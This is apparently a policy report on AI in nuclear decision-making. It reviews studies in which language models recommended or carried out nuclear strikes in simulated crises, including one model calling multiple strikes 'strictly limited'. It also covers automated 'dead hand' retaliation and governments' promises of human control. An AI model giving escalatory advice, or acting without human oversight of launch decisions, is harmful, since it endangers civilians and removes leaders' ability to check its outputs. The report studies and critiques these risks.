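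The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek this figure was 42%. An officer who asked it once might be advised to make a nuclear threat and never learn that asking again would have produced a milder recommendation.

Some of this disagreement comes from the test itself, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model's output vary between runs and shuffled the order of the options each time. A different setting could make a model's answers more consistent, but it would not improve the advice. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, and it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Asking a model the same question several times is an easy way to discover that its advice is unreliable, but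 agreement between the answers is weak evidence that the advice is good.

### Why the results differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, as did Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which examined whether the language of a prompt affects a model's decision to launch. GPT-5.2's results show how much a single model's apparent willingness to use nuclear weapons depends on the test.

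| Test | Condition | Result for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Single escalation questions | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Games without a deadline | Reached 450 or higher on 17% of sides |
| Payne | Games with a deadline | Reached 450 or higher on 100% of sides |
| Touchent | Three scenarios in several languages | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |

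Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while the 95% figure is a share of games, each of which gives both sides many chances to use a nuclear weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one use. A model that almost never recommends nuclear use when asked once could therefore use nuclear weapons in many long games. This matters for models used as advisers because staff would probably consult them repeatedly during a crisis.

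The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the situations and the rules. Under Payne's scoring, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and won if it gained enough. The conditions for victory did not take civilian deaths into account. A model that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent attacked would have lost territory, which could explain why none did so. Jensen and colleagues' questions had no score and no opponent to beat.

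The studies also give different impressions of how easily wording can change a model's answer. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying the state's survival was in danger and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. These additions increased the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but the other five models did not change significantly. Because the rest of the scenario stayed the same, this is better evidence about wording than Payne's deadlines, which came with new facts and stakes.

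Changing the country that the model advised had a larger effect. Across the eight models, the average share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable because states have different doctrines. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Jensen and colleagues therefore do not call the difference a bias.

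A change caused only by the language of the prompt is harder to justify. Touchent ran each combination of model, scenario and language 30 times. When the state had a dominant position, Claude Sonnet launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. In a desperate position, Claude Opus launched in 90% of the English runs and 43% of the Japanese ones. GPT-5.2's consistency across languages is not very reassuring, because it launched nearly every time in all of them. A military that tested a model in English could not assume the results would hold for an ally using it in Japanese.

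These results apply only to the model versions tested. OpenAI said it began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 the same month, and 9to5Google reported that Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon. None of the studies tested these models. Newer models may be more or less restrained, and the differences between the older ones show no clear trend that would help predict which.

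### Would an adviser behave like a player?

No state is publicly known to let a language model choose whether to use nuclear weapons, and Payne writes that nobody proposes it. A model told to win a game may also behave differently from one asked to advise a real government. Some of the models' written reasoning reads like that of a player following instructions. Claude, playing a rising power, wrote that "the scenario explicitly states this opportunity may not come again" and concluded that it had to press its advantage. Gemini often described unpredictability as a useful tool, but the game's instructions had already described one leader as unpredictable.

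Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style, so the historical setting did not determine the results. This is good evidence that the models differ, but all three played under rules that rewarded escalation, so it doesn't show that they would use nuclear weapons as much overall under other rules.

A model might also treat the exercise as fiction. Thrillers and strategy games contain far more nuclear launches than history does, and an invented superpower led by "Premier Beta" may resemble them more than a government briefing. Jensen and colleagues used real country names, which might reduce this problem, but their scenarios were still stylised, and a model could presumably recognise them as a test. Nobody knows whether a model that believed the crisis was real would be more cautious.

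Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models should not be treated as wargames, because wargames study how people make decisions and these games provide data only about models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how human leaders would act, but a much weaker one to using them to judge whether a model is fit to advise those leaders, since that judgement concerns the model's own behaviour.

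Panda and Reddie argue that the models escalated because the texts available for training contain much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires rivals to believe them, while officials express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record would therefore get a distorted picture of how leaders think. Panda and Reddie admit that this is only a plausible explanation, but if it is right, the distortion would affect a model's advice as well as its play.

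It is not clear that people would do better. No humans played in Payne's study, so it can't support a newspaper headline, which AI Frontiers calls accurate, that said AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers to their questions either. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that the value of AI support should be judged against existing human procedures, but these studies cover only the AI side.

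Still, a model can influence a decision without making it. Suppose a model drafts four options for a President and all of them involve force. The President can reject the whole list, but with ten minutes left is more likely to choose from it, and so to decide without considering a ceasefire. Automation bias could add to this effect but isn't required for it, since even a sceptical reader may not notice what a list leaves out.

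The studies give some reason to expect such lists. Payne's models never chose any of the concessions available to them. Jensen and colleagues' models suggested nuclear threats fairly readily, and the researchers warn that advice of this kind could help make such threats seem normal. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 described its campaign of multiple nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". If a model presented its advice this way, a tired official might give the wording more weight than the number of weapons involved.

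A better test would have teams of officers play the leader, randomly assign them to work with a model, a human analyst or no adviser, and compare their decisions. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) proposes experimental wargames to study how decision-support AI might reshape a nuclear crisis. Such a game would still be artificial, but it would measure the adviser's effect on people, which games between models cannot do.

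### Could a model find a way out?

The best argument for using these models is that they might help planners find ways to end a crisis. Peters suggests that a commander could ask a model which of several strike options would most likely end a conflict, and which would most likely lead to full nuclear war. He considers it irresponsible not to use models if they can predict an enemy's reactions better than people can.

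The evidence that language models can predict an opponent's actions in a nuclear crisis is weak. In Payne's games, the models predicted their opponent's next action to within 50 points in 51% to 66% of cases, but 50 points covers a wide range of actions at the lower end of the escalation scale. A model that predicted artillery exchanges on the border (60 points) would have been counted as correct if its opponent had launched an all-out conventional war (100 points). The models also underestimated their opponent's next action by 200 points or more in 6% to 11% of cases, sometimes just before a nuclear attack. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real strike, but predicted only another threat and lost that turn. The opponents were also language models, and a Chinese leader would probably be harder to predict.

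In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, written for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay uses language models to explore how a war might develop rather than forecast its course. He gives a model doctrine, history and wargaming results, requires it to weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the scenario hundreds of times. His scenarios include a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider one between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. In the simulations, a side tended to use nuclear weapons when it was about to lose a regional war, well before its survival was at stake. Nuclear use usually stayed limited, and most of the wars ended in stalemate, a pause or hard bargaining.

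Keay says that exercises with human players led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use is most plausible. This agreement is encouraging, but the model learned about the war from material he chose, and he does not name the model or give exact numbers of runs. His results also show that models simulating a conflict do not always escalate to all-out war. A model required to consider restraint can produce outcomes that Payne's scoring discouraged.

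Panda and Reddie prefer to keep people as the players and use models in supporting roles. A model could write scenarios, suggest how an adversary might respond to a player's move, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' stated reasons did not match their decisions. They also want strategists to write more about de-escalation, partly so future models can learn from it.

In Jensen and colleagues' study, models sometimes proposed alternatives to the listed options when the format allowed it. The researchers repeated a small sample of the questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all topics, the alternatives mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Only 1 of the 40 alternatives included a nuclear element.

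Planners could use proposals like these without trusting the model. If it suggested that both navies withdraw 50 miles while a neutral country inspected a damaged base, officers and diplomats could judge the idea on its merits, as they would a junior analyst's. They could not judge Peters's 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii in this way, because there is no record of similar crises to show whether the right figure was 0.2% or 10%. The difference might decide whether a President ordered the attack on Hainan.

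## Why would a state automate retaliation, and what would it risk?

The uses of AI described so far leave the launch decision to a leader. A state might automate part of that decision if it feared a decapitation strike, a surprise attack that kills everyone with the authority to order a launch or destroys the links that carry the order. The state's missiles might survive such an attack, but their crews would receive no order to fire. A rival that believed it could carry out this kind of strike might stop expecting retaliation, and so no longer be deterred.

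A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike could plan to launch on warning, but it might then start a war over a false alarm. Automated retaliation could instead let leaders wait to see whether an alarm is real, if they believe that their forces will respond even after the leaders are dead. Automation could therefore reduce the risk of a mistaken launch on warning while adding another internal risk. Whether it lowers the overall risk depends on what triggers the system and who can stop it.

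### Perimeter

In the early years of the Soviet missile force, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general-purpose military communications system (Podvig 2025). Russia now has a dedicated system for this. Ryabikhin describes a computer-aided command system called Kazbek, whose portable terminal is the "nuclear briefcase", and a central command post for the land-based missiles in a bunker 30 metres under a town near Moscow. A heavy attack on the Moscow area might still disable much of this.

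The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, as a backup. Colonel Valery Yarynich's superiors assigned him to perfect the "troubled" and partly automatic system (West Hawaii Today, 2012). It went on combat duty in 1985.

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how Perimeter worked. Once someone had activated it, the system used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* says that Perimeter also included a rocket that could transmit the launch command to the missile forces below. The United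 States had a similar rocket system, without the automatic trigger.

Accounts differ on how much of Perimeter was automatic. The War Zone says that for years experts described it as a complete doomsday machine, with no person involved. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* still describes it roughly that way, saying that all the remaining missiles launch once the sensors detect flashes and radioactivity. Some of the disagreement may come from writers describing different steps. Detection was automatic, and sending the order probably was too, but an officer had to make the decision in between.

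With the officer included, a false launch would require four conditions at once: leaders have activated the system, the sensors indicate an explosion, the link is dead, and the officer chooses to fire. This is much safer than acting on a single alarm, but the conditions are not independent. Leaders would be most likely to activate Perimeter in a crisis, and one accidental or terrorist nuclear explosion in Moscow could both set off the sensors and cut the link. The officer would have the authority to refuse, but might have no information except what the system displayed. RAND, an American research organisation, treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to inadvertent nuclear war.

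Perimeter's current condition is uncertain. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News, and in 2018 a former commander said it had "even been improved". Neither statement shows that it now uses AI. Both men also had a reason to say it works, because the claim helps deter an attack even if it is false.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

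Lowther and McGiffin (2019) argued in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* that the United States might need an automated system of its own, mainly because warning times were shrinking. Submarine-launched missiles had already cut the warning from about 30 minutes to about 15, and a RAND engineer they quote said that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Lowther and McGiffin also worry that hard-to-detect cruise missiles could destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

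Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the President would decide in advance how to respond to various kinds of attack. AI would then detect an attack, select the matching response and direct the forces. They also considered three alternatives, in which the United States would build forces able to absorb a first strike, plan to strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent, or deploy missiles close to its rivals so that those rivals had equally little warning and might agree to negotiate. They saw drawbacks in each, and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, whichever option Washington chose.

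The article expresses more doubt than its title suggests. It says AI might help only "to a small degree", and that software can't learn nuclear war by repetition as it learned the board game Go. Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had missed this nuance. But the pair returned to the idea in 2024, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, which says a President should be able to either direct the forces manually or have pre-selected responses carried out automatically.

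The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) found "eerie similarities" between the proposal and Perimeter. The proposal is arguably riskier. Perimeter left the decision to an officer, and only after it detected a nuclear explosion. Lowther and McGiffin's system would choose a response based on its own assessment of an incoming attack, which makes it an automated form of launch on warning. A false alarm like the one Petrov dismissed in 1983 could set it off. Its designers could require radar confirmation of satellite warnings, but waiting for it would use up the time the system was meant to save.

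O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, disputes that warning times have shrunk. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle is harder to track than an ordinary intercontinental missile, but he says it is slower over a long flight, which gives the President more time. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo cannot reach the nuclear headquarters in Nebraska. For decades, submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington. The age of that threat weakens the claim that new weapons require a new kind of command system, though it doesn't show that anyone has solved the problem.

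O'Brien also argues that the software would have to rely on incomplete or false data. Both players in Go can see every stone, whereas in a war the enemy destroys sensors and sends false signals. The software might fail to retaliate after a real attack if it held back whenever its data were incomplete, or launch by mistake if it tolerated gaps. AI would also do little against the hard-to-detect missiles that worry Lowther and McGiffin, because it would depend on the same sensors that had missed them. Only a system that waited for explosions, as Perimeter did, could respond to an attack that came without warning.

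O'Brien does want AI in intelligence work. In 1962 American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship at a base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. Software that linked them in time would have alerted President Kennedy's advisers, while they were planning an invasion, that nuclear warheads might already be in Cuba, and it would have needed no authority over any weapon.

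### Automation as a threat

A dead hand is meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz examine a different purpose for automation, making a threat believable. Suppose a nuclear-armed state invades a small neighbour and warns a nuclear-armed alliance that it will use nuclear weapons if the alliance intervenes. The alliance has good reason to doubt this. If it intervened, the invader's leader would have to choose between losing the neighbour and starting a nuclear war that could destroy his own country, and he would probably rather lose the neighbour.

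Handing the launch decision to a computer removes that choice, because the computer would launch even if doing so were suicidal. Political scientists call this tying one's hands. It is usually compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash.

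An automated system meant to deter intervention would be more dangerous than Perimeter. A retaliation system can reassure its owner even if it is secret, but this one would deter a rival only if the rival knew about it and believed the threat. The threat is less believable if the owner can easily cancel a launch, so the owner has a reason to remove the override that could stop a false one. The system would also have to react to aircraft and conventional missiles, which are common in any crisis, whereas Perimeter was built to detect nuclear explosions, which almost never happen by accident. A training flight that strayed off course might trigger a launch.

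### The experiments on British voters and politicians

Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether such threats would work. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, the war in Ukraine had formally ended in 2025 and Vladimir Putin was still in power. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

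In one version, Putin would decide whether to fire. In the other, he announced that Russian AI would launch automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the second, the automated system was switched on. To measure the threat's credibility, the researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this red line. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether respondents would support Britain joining in the use of missiles or strike aircraft.

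The first experiment, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, and about half read each version. The second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060 others. It left out the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions less different. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) with the milder wording. Because the group was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

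| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia fires if NATO crosses the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change (38.5% and 39.1%) |
| Willingness to cross the line | Down | Down, but not significantly | Support down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change (26.3% and 28.2%) |

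In the first experiment, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the others. But overall support for crossing it stayed between 42% and 47%. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or how much people supported military spending or nuclear disarmament. Opinion on these was already so lopsided that it had little room to move.

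A human threat also had a considerable effect. According to the 2025 version of the paper by Schwartz and Horowitz, respondents in the first experiment began with a vague warning from Putin that did not mention nuclear weapons, after which 54% supported crossing the line. Support fell to 45% after an explicit nuclear threat of either kind. A leader could get much of the benefit of an automated threat by making an explicit nuclear threat without giving a computer control of anything.

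The MPs backed down more when the threat was automated, but they didn't find it any more credible. This doesn't fit the theory well, because automation is supposed to make people back down by convincing them that the threat is real. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or thought an unprecedented machine would give them an easier excuse to offer voters. The result may also be partly due to chance. A shift of 9 points among 117 MPs is a net change of about ten people, and backing down was the only one of the three measures that changed significantly.

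Even among the public, belief that Russia would fire explained only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition to NATO crossing the line. Fear of an accident might explain some of the rest. But that would be an odd reason to give in unless doing so persuaded Russia to switch off the automated system, since the system could misfire whether or not NATO crossed the line.

The experiments' biggest limitation is that respondents had to assume the system existed, while a real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, acknowledge that a state would be very unlikely to share its source code, and that if automation is useful for coercion, states have a reason to claim it falsely. They argue that a reasonable chance that the claim is true could be enough to coerce an opponent, but the experiments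 did not vary this chance. They also call the effects "meaningful but modest". The results suggest that a desperate leader might be tempted to automate a threat, but they are much weaker evidence that the threat would succeed.

### How reliable would it have to be?

Suppose a state faces a 10 in 10,000 chance of deliberate nuclear attack each year, and automated retaliation cuts this to 8 in 10,000 by convincing its rival that a decapitation strike would fail. If the system also adds a yearly chance of false launch above 2 in 10,000, the added risk outweighs the benefit, assuming a false launch does as much harm as an attack. That assumption is reasonable because the victim of a false launch would probably retaliate.

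More generally, automation makes the state safer only if

*f* < (*a* − *b*) ÷ *k*,

where *a* and *b* are the yearly chances of attack without and with the system, *f* is the yearly chance of a false launch that it adds, and *k* is the harm from a false launch relative to the harm from an attack. If a false launch did half as much harm, the limit would rise to 1 in 2,500. If the rival already expected retaliation from submarines, automation might cut the chance of attack only from 10 to 9.9 in 10,000, and the limit would fall to 1 in 100,000.

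Defenders of a dead hand could reply that it also prevents some mistaken launches by people, if it lets leaders wait out false alarms. Suppose it cut the annual chance of such a launch from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The total gain would double, and the state could tolerate a false launch by the system once in 2,500 years. This argument is fair for a system like Perimeter, which waits for explosions, but it doesn't apply to Lowther and McGiffin's system, which would itself launch on warning.

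The owner would struggle to show that the real false-launch rate was below the limit. To be 95% confident of a rate below 1 in 5,000 a year from operating experience alone, it would need about 15,000 years without a false launch. Perimeter went on duty 41 years ago. If its false-launch rate were 1 in 100 a year, fifty times the limit, it would have had a 66% chance of no false launches in that time. The 41 years also overstate its operating experience, because according to Lowther and McGiffin the Soviet leadership meant to activate it only in exceptional circumstances. Engineers can simulate thousands of years of operation, but only with the faults and events they have thought of.

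The benefit is just as hard to establish, since nobody can observe whether the chance of attack fell from 10 to 8 in 10,000 or didn't fall at all. A state that automates retaliation doesn't know how much risk it is accepting or how much it gains, so it matters a great deal whether it could get the same assurance some other way.

### Other ways to guarantee retaliation

Missile submarines are the best alternative for states that can afford them. An attacker that destroys the capital still has to expect retaliation from submarines it cannot find. O'Brien suggests that the United States could send them to sea with letters of last resort, like those that British captains carry. A captain who loses contact with home can wait for days and listen for signs that the country still exists, whereas a system built to respond before a missile lands six minutes after launch cannot wait. But if the captain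 reaches the wrong conclusion, there might be nobody to correct him.

Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on surviving forces means accepting many American deaths in the first strike. But an automatic launch would not stop the incoming warheads, so it could save those people only by deterring the attack, which submarines also do. Their objection about cost is stronger. If the country relied on surviving forces, they would want land-based missiles moved onto roads and railways, which would radically change a modernisation plan that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years.

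Leaders can also delegate authority to other people. Schwartz and Horowitz write that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. Delegation increases the risk of unauthorised use, and it is hard to decide how far down the chain of command the authority should go. The host of ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* asks whether it should pass to a 50-year-old in Nebraska or a 35-year-old in West Germany. But an officer can doubt the evidence and refuse to fire. Perimeter was itself a form of delegation, and it usefully passed authority down only after an explosion and a lost link. A state could copy that feature with simple fixed rules, without machine learning.

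If a state fears that an attack will cut its command links, the obvious remedy is to build better ones. O'Brien recommends mobile command posts, duplicate infrastructure and restoring mid-air refuelling to the President's aircraft so it can stay up longer. Rockets that broadcast launch orders serve the same purpose. Because crews check each order against sealed codes, a fault in a spare link is far more likely to lose a genuine order than to create a false one. Better links do not help if everyone with the authority to order a launch is dead, so a state would still need submarines with sealed instructions or some form of delegation.

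These remedies don't suit every nuclear-armed state as well as they suit the United States. ChinaTalk, summarizing its interview with two former US officials, wrote that America doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command "but Russia does". Automation would add most to deterrence in a state with few submarines at sea and a leadership concentrated in one city. A smaller nuclear power in that position may also have few satellites and radars with which to check whether an alarm is false.

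## What have states promised about human control, and what do the words cover?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly committed to keeping people in control of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these commitments would conflict with a dead hand that fires with no officer involved. But most set no limit on AI in the work that leads to a launch decision, which is where a false belief about an attack would usually start.

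The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of the official statements and describes a "broad but loose consensus" that lacks agreed definitions. Rivals and legislators can hold a government only to the words it used, so the exact wording matters.

### The broad form and the narrow form

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made the broadest promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the sensors and reports that shape what a leader believes, and "executing" covers the people who carry out the order. The promise doesn't mention AI, so it also applies to older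 kinds of automation.

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower statement in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This covers only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch after reading a language model's summary would have complied with it, even if nobody had checked the summary.

| Text | Main words | Form |
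|---|---|---|
| UK defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons", whatever use Britain makes of AI | Government strategy |
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Joint working paper |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | A human "in the loop" for the same critical actions | Policy review |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Leaders' statement |
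| Section 1638, December 2024 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | US statute |
| Pakistan's submission to the UN | "meaningful human control" over employment decisions | Comment on a resolution |
| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Government white paper |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Speech |
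| US national report, May 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing", "in all cases" | Report to a treaty conference |
| Russian national report, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Report to a treaty conference |
| French national report, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 paper | Report to a treaty conference |
| India, October 2026 | "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans" | Speech |

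Besides the original three, the Arms Control Association lists only Pakistan as accepting the broad form. All four states endorsed the "Blueprint for Action", which came out of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea and repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly. The Association lists no such endorsement by China, Russia or India.

Biden and Xi agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 concerns carrying out that decision. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) treats the two as the same policy.

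The American wording has also changed. The 2022 posture review promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the President's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 report drops that phrase and adds "in all cases". The new wording is broader if it requires a person to take part in every action that informs the President, critical or not, but weaker if one person somewhere between the sensor and the President is enough. The Arms Control Association treats the report as reaffirming existing policy, which is probably how the administration meant it.

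India's wording on human control narrowed during 2026. In February its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control, a phrase that could cover decisions about targets or alert levels. By October, according to News India Times (2026), the Indian delegate Manish Tewari spoke only of the decision to use the weapons, and said that humans "should" make it, not that they would. He also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions". Two speeches by different people are weak evidence of a change in policy.

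Israel and North Korea do not appear in the Association's list. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it has no public doctrine in which to make such a promise. North Korea has a public doctrine, but its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would follow standing orders, and there is no good public evidence that AI is involved.

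### Four cases

Four invented systems show how much the wording matters:

- **A filter.** Software screens 10,000 infrared readings a night and deletes the 9,990 that it classes as harmless before an officer sees them.
- **A ranking.** Software scores 40 strike options and shows the planners only the best three.
- **A briefing.** A language model writes the page that the leader reads about the crisis, and nobody compares it with the original reports.
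- **A dead hand.** The leader switches on a system like Perimeter in a crisis. If its sensors and links later indicate that the leadership is dead, it sends the launch order without asking an officer.

The table gives the most natural reading of each text. "Allowed" means only that the wording sets no limit.

| Wording | Filter | Ranking | Briefing | Dead hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad form (2022 paper, 2022 posture review, 2024 blueprint, French report) | Needs human control if "critical" | Needs human control if "critical" | Needs human control if "critical" | Forbidden |
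| US report, 2026 | Needs a person in the loop | Needs a person in the loop | Needs a person in the loop | Forbidden |
| Section 1638 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Against policy if it uses AI |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
| UK strategy, 2022 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
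| India, February 2026 | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
| India, October 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
| Pakistan's submission | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" | Depends on "meaningful" | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
| China, 2025 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden, unless a decision in advance counts |
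| Russia, 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

None of these texts bans AI from the first three jobs. The broad form comes closest to restricting it, but its effect depends on what "critical" means. A filter that could delete the only trace of a real attack, or let a cloud through as a missile, seems critical in any ordinary sense of the word. The three governments would then be committed to "human control and involvement" over it. An official could claim that an engineer met this commitment by choosing the filter's settings, a critic could insist that an officer must look at the deleted readings, and nothing in the paper would settle the argument.

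The American phrase "in the loop" is also unclear when applied to a filter. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, written for weapons, requires a human operator to select specific targets and authorise engaging them. That fits a missile battery well, but a filter doesn't engage targets, so it's hard to say what its operator would have to authorise.

The ranking and the briefing show a different weakness, because people are already involved in both. Planners choose among the three options they see, and an aide may read the briefing before handing it over. A government could therefore claim to meet even the broad form, although the planners never saw the other 37 options and the aide could not know what the model left out. Pakistan's word "meaningful" might exclude such limited involvement, but its submission, as the Association quotes it, does not define the word.

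Another promise in the 2022 paper may apply more directly to these cases. The three governments said they continue to adopt procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". If AI let commanders ask for a decision sooner, leaving less time to check the briefing, that would work against this promise even if a person approved every step. The paper doesn't specify how much time is sufficient.

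Section 1638 does not restrict the first three systems. In the copy held by AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), Congress declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, whether through the way weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, or the principle of positive human action. None of these concerns what the President is told about an attack. The same section describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early-warning networks and make planning more efficient. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, likewise says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the provision allows AI in early warning. The section does cover software that checks whether a launch order is genuine, a use the other texts don't mention by name.

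Even with a dead hand, which seems like the easy case, the owner could argue that a human made the decision when the leader switched the system on. The Biden–Xi wording doesn't exclude this argument, because it doesn't specify when a person must decide. China's white paper might even support it. The stated purpose of human control there is "to prevent unauthorized actions", and a launch the leader approved in advance is arguably authorised.

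Britain already relies on decisions made in advance, in the Prime Minister's letters to submarine captains, and evidently regards them as compatible with human political control. The broad form of the promise, which Britain also accepted, requires human involvement in executing the decision as well. A captain who reads the letter and fires provides that involvement, which a computer program containing the same instructions would not. Without this requirement, it isn't obvious why a program would be less compatible with political control than a letter.

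Russia's wording is the hardest to apply. A "decisive role" in the whole field of nuclear weapons could mean that a person decides every launch, or only that leaders decide when to activate an automatic system. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would satisfy either reading because it left the last step to an officer. Kimball also quotes the Russian report as calling Russia's approach an "immutable constant" as technology advances. Other governments can infer from this that Russia does not plan to change its practice, but they cannot learn from it what that practice is.

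Section 1638 also has a gap because it restricts only "artificial intelligence". A dead hand could follow a few fixed rules, such as launching after three explosions and an hour of silence on the link. Lawyers could dispute whether such a system counts as AI, though it would be just as automatic as one that does.

### How binding are the promises at home?

A government can abandon a political statement by making a different one. The Pentagon's February 2026 statement to The Washington Post is a press statement with no legal force. The 2022 working paper and the Biden–Xi statement carry more diplomatic weight, because breaking them would embarrass a government in front of others. But neither is a treaty, and a government could drop either without a vote in its legislature. The British, Chinese, Russian, French, Indian and Pakistani texts in the table are also statements of policy rather than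 laws.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Congress Committees Seek New Nuclear Systems* describes an existing law that requires the US President to report on nuclear employment strategy after a posture review, 60 days before carrying out any changes. This gives Congress time to object, but the reporting requirement does not itself let Congress block the changes. A change in warning software also might not count as a change in employment strategy.

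Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Officers have to follow it, but the department that issued it can easily rewrite it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology*, Congress has required notice within 30 days of any change, so legislators might learn of one only afterwards. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told a Senate subcommittee that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as expecting such policies to change more often than before. He was talking about sea mines and missile defence, not nuclear launch.

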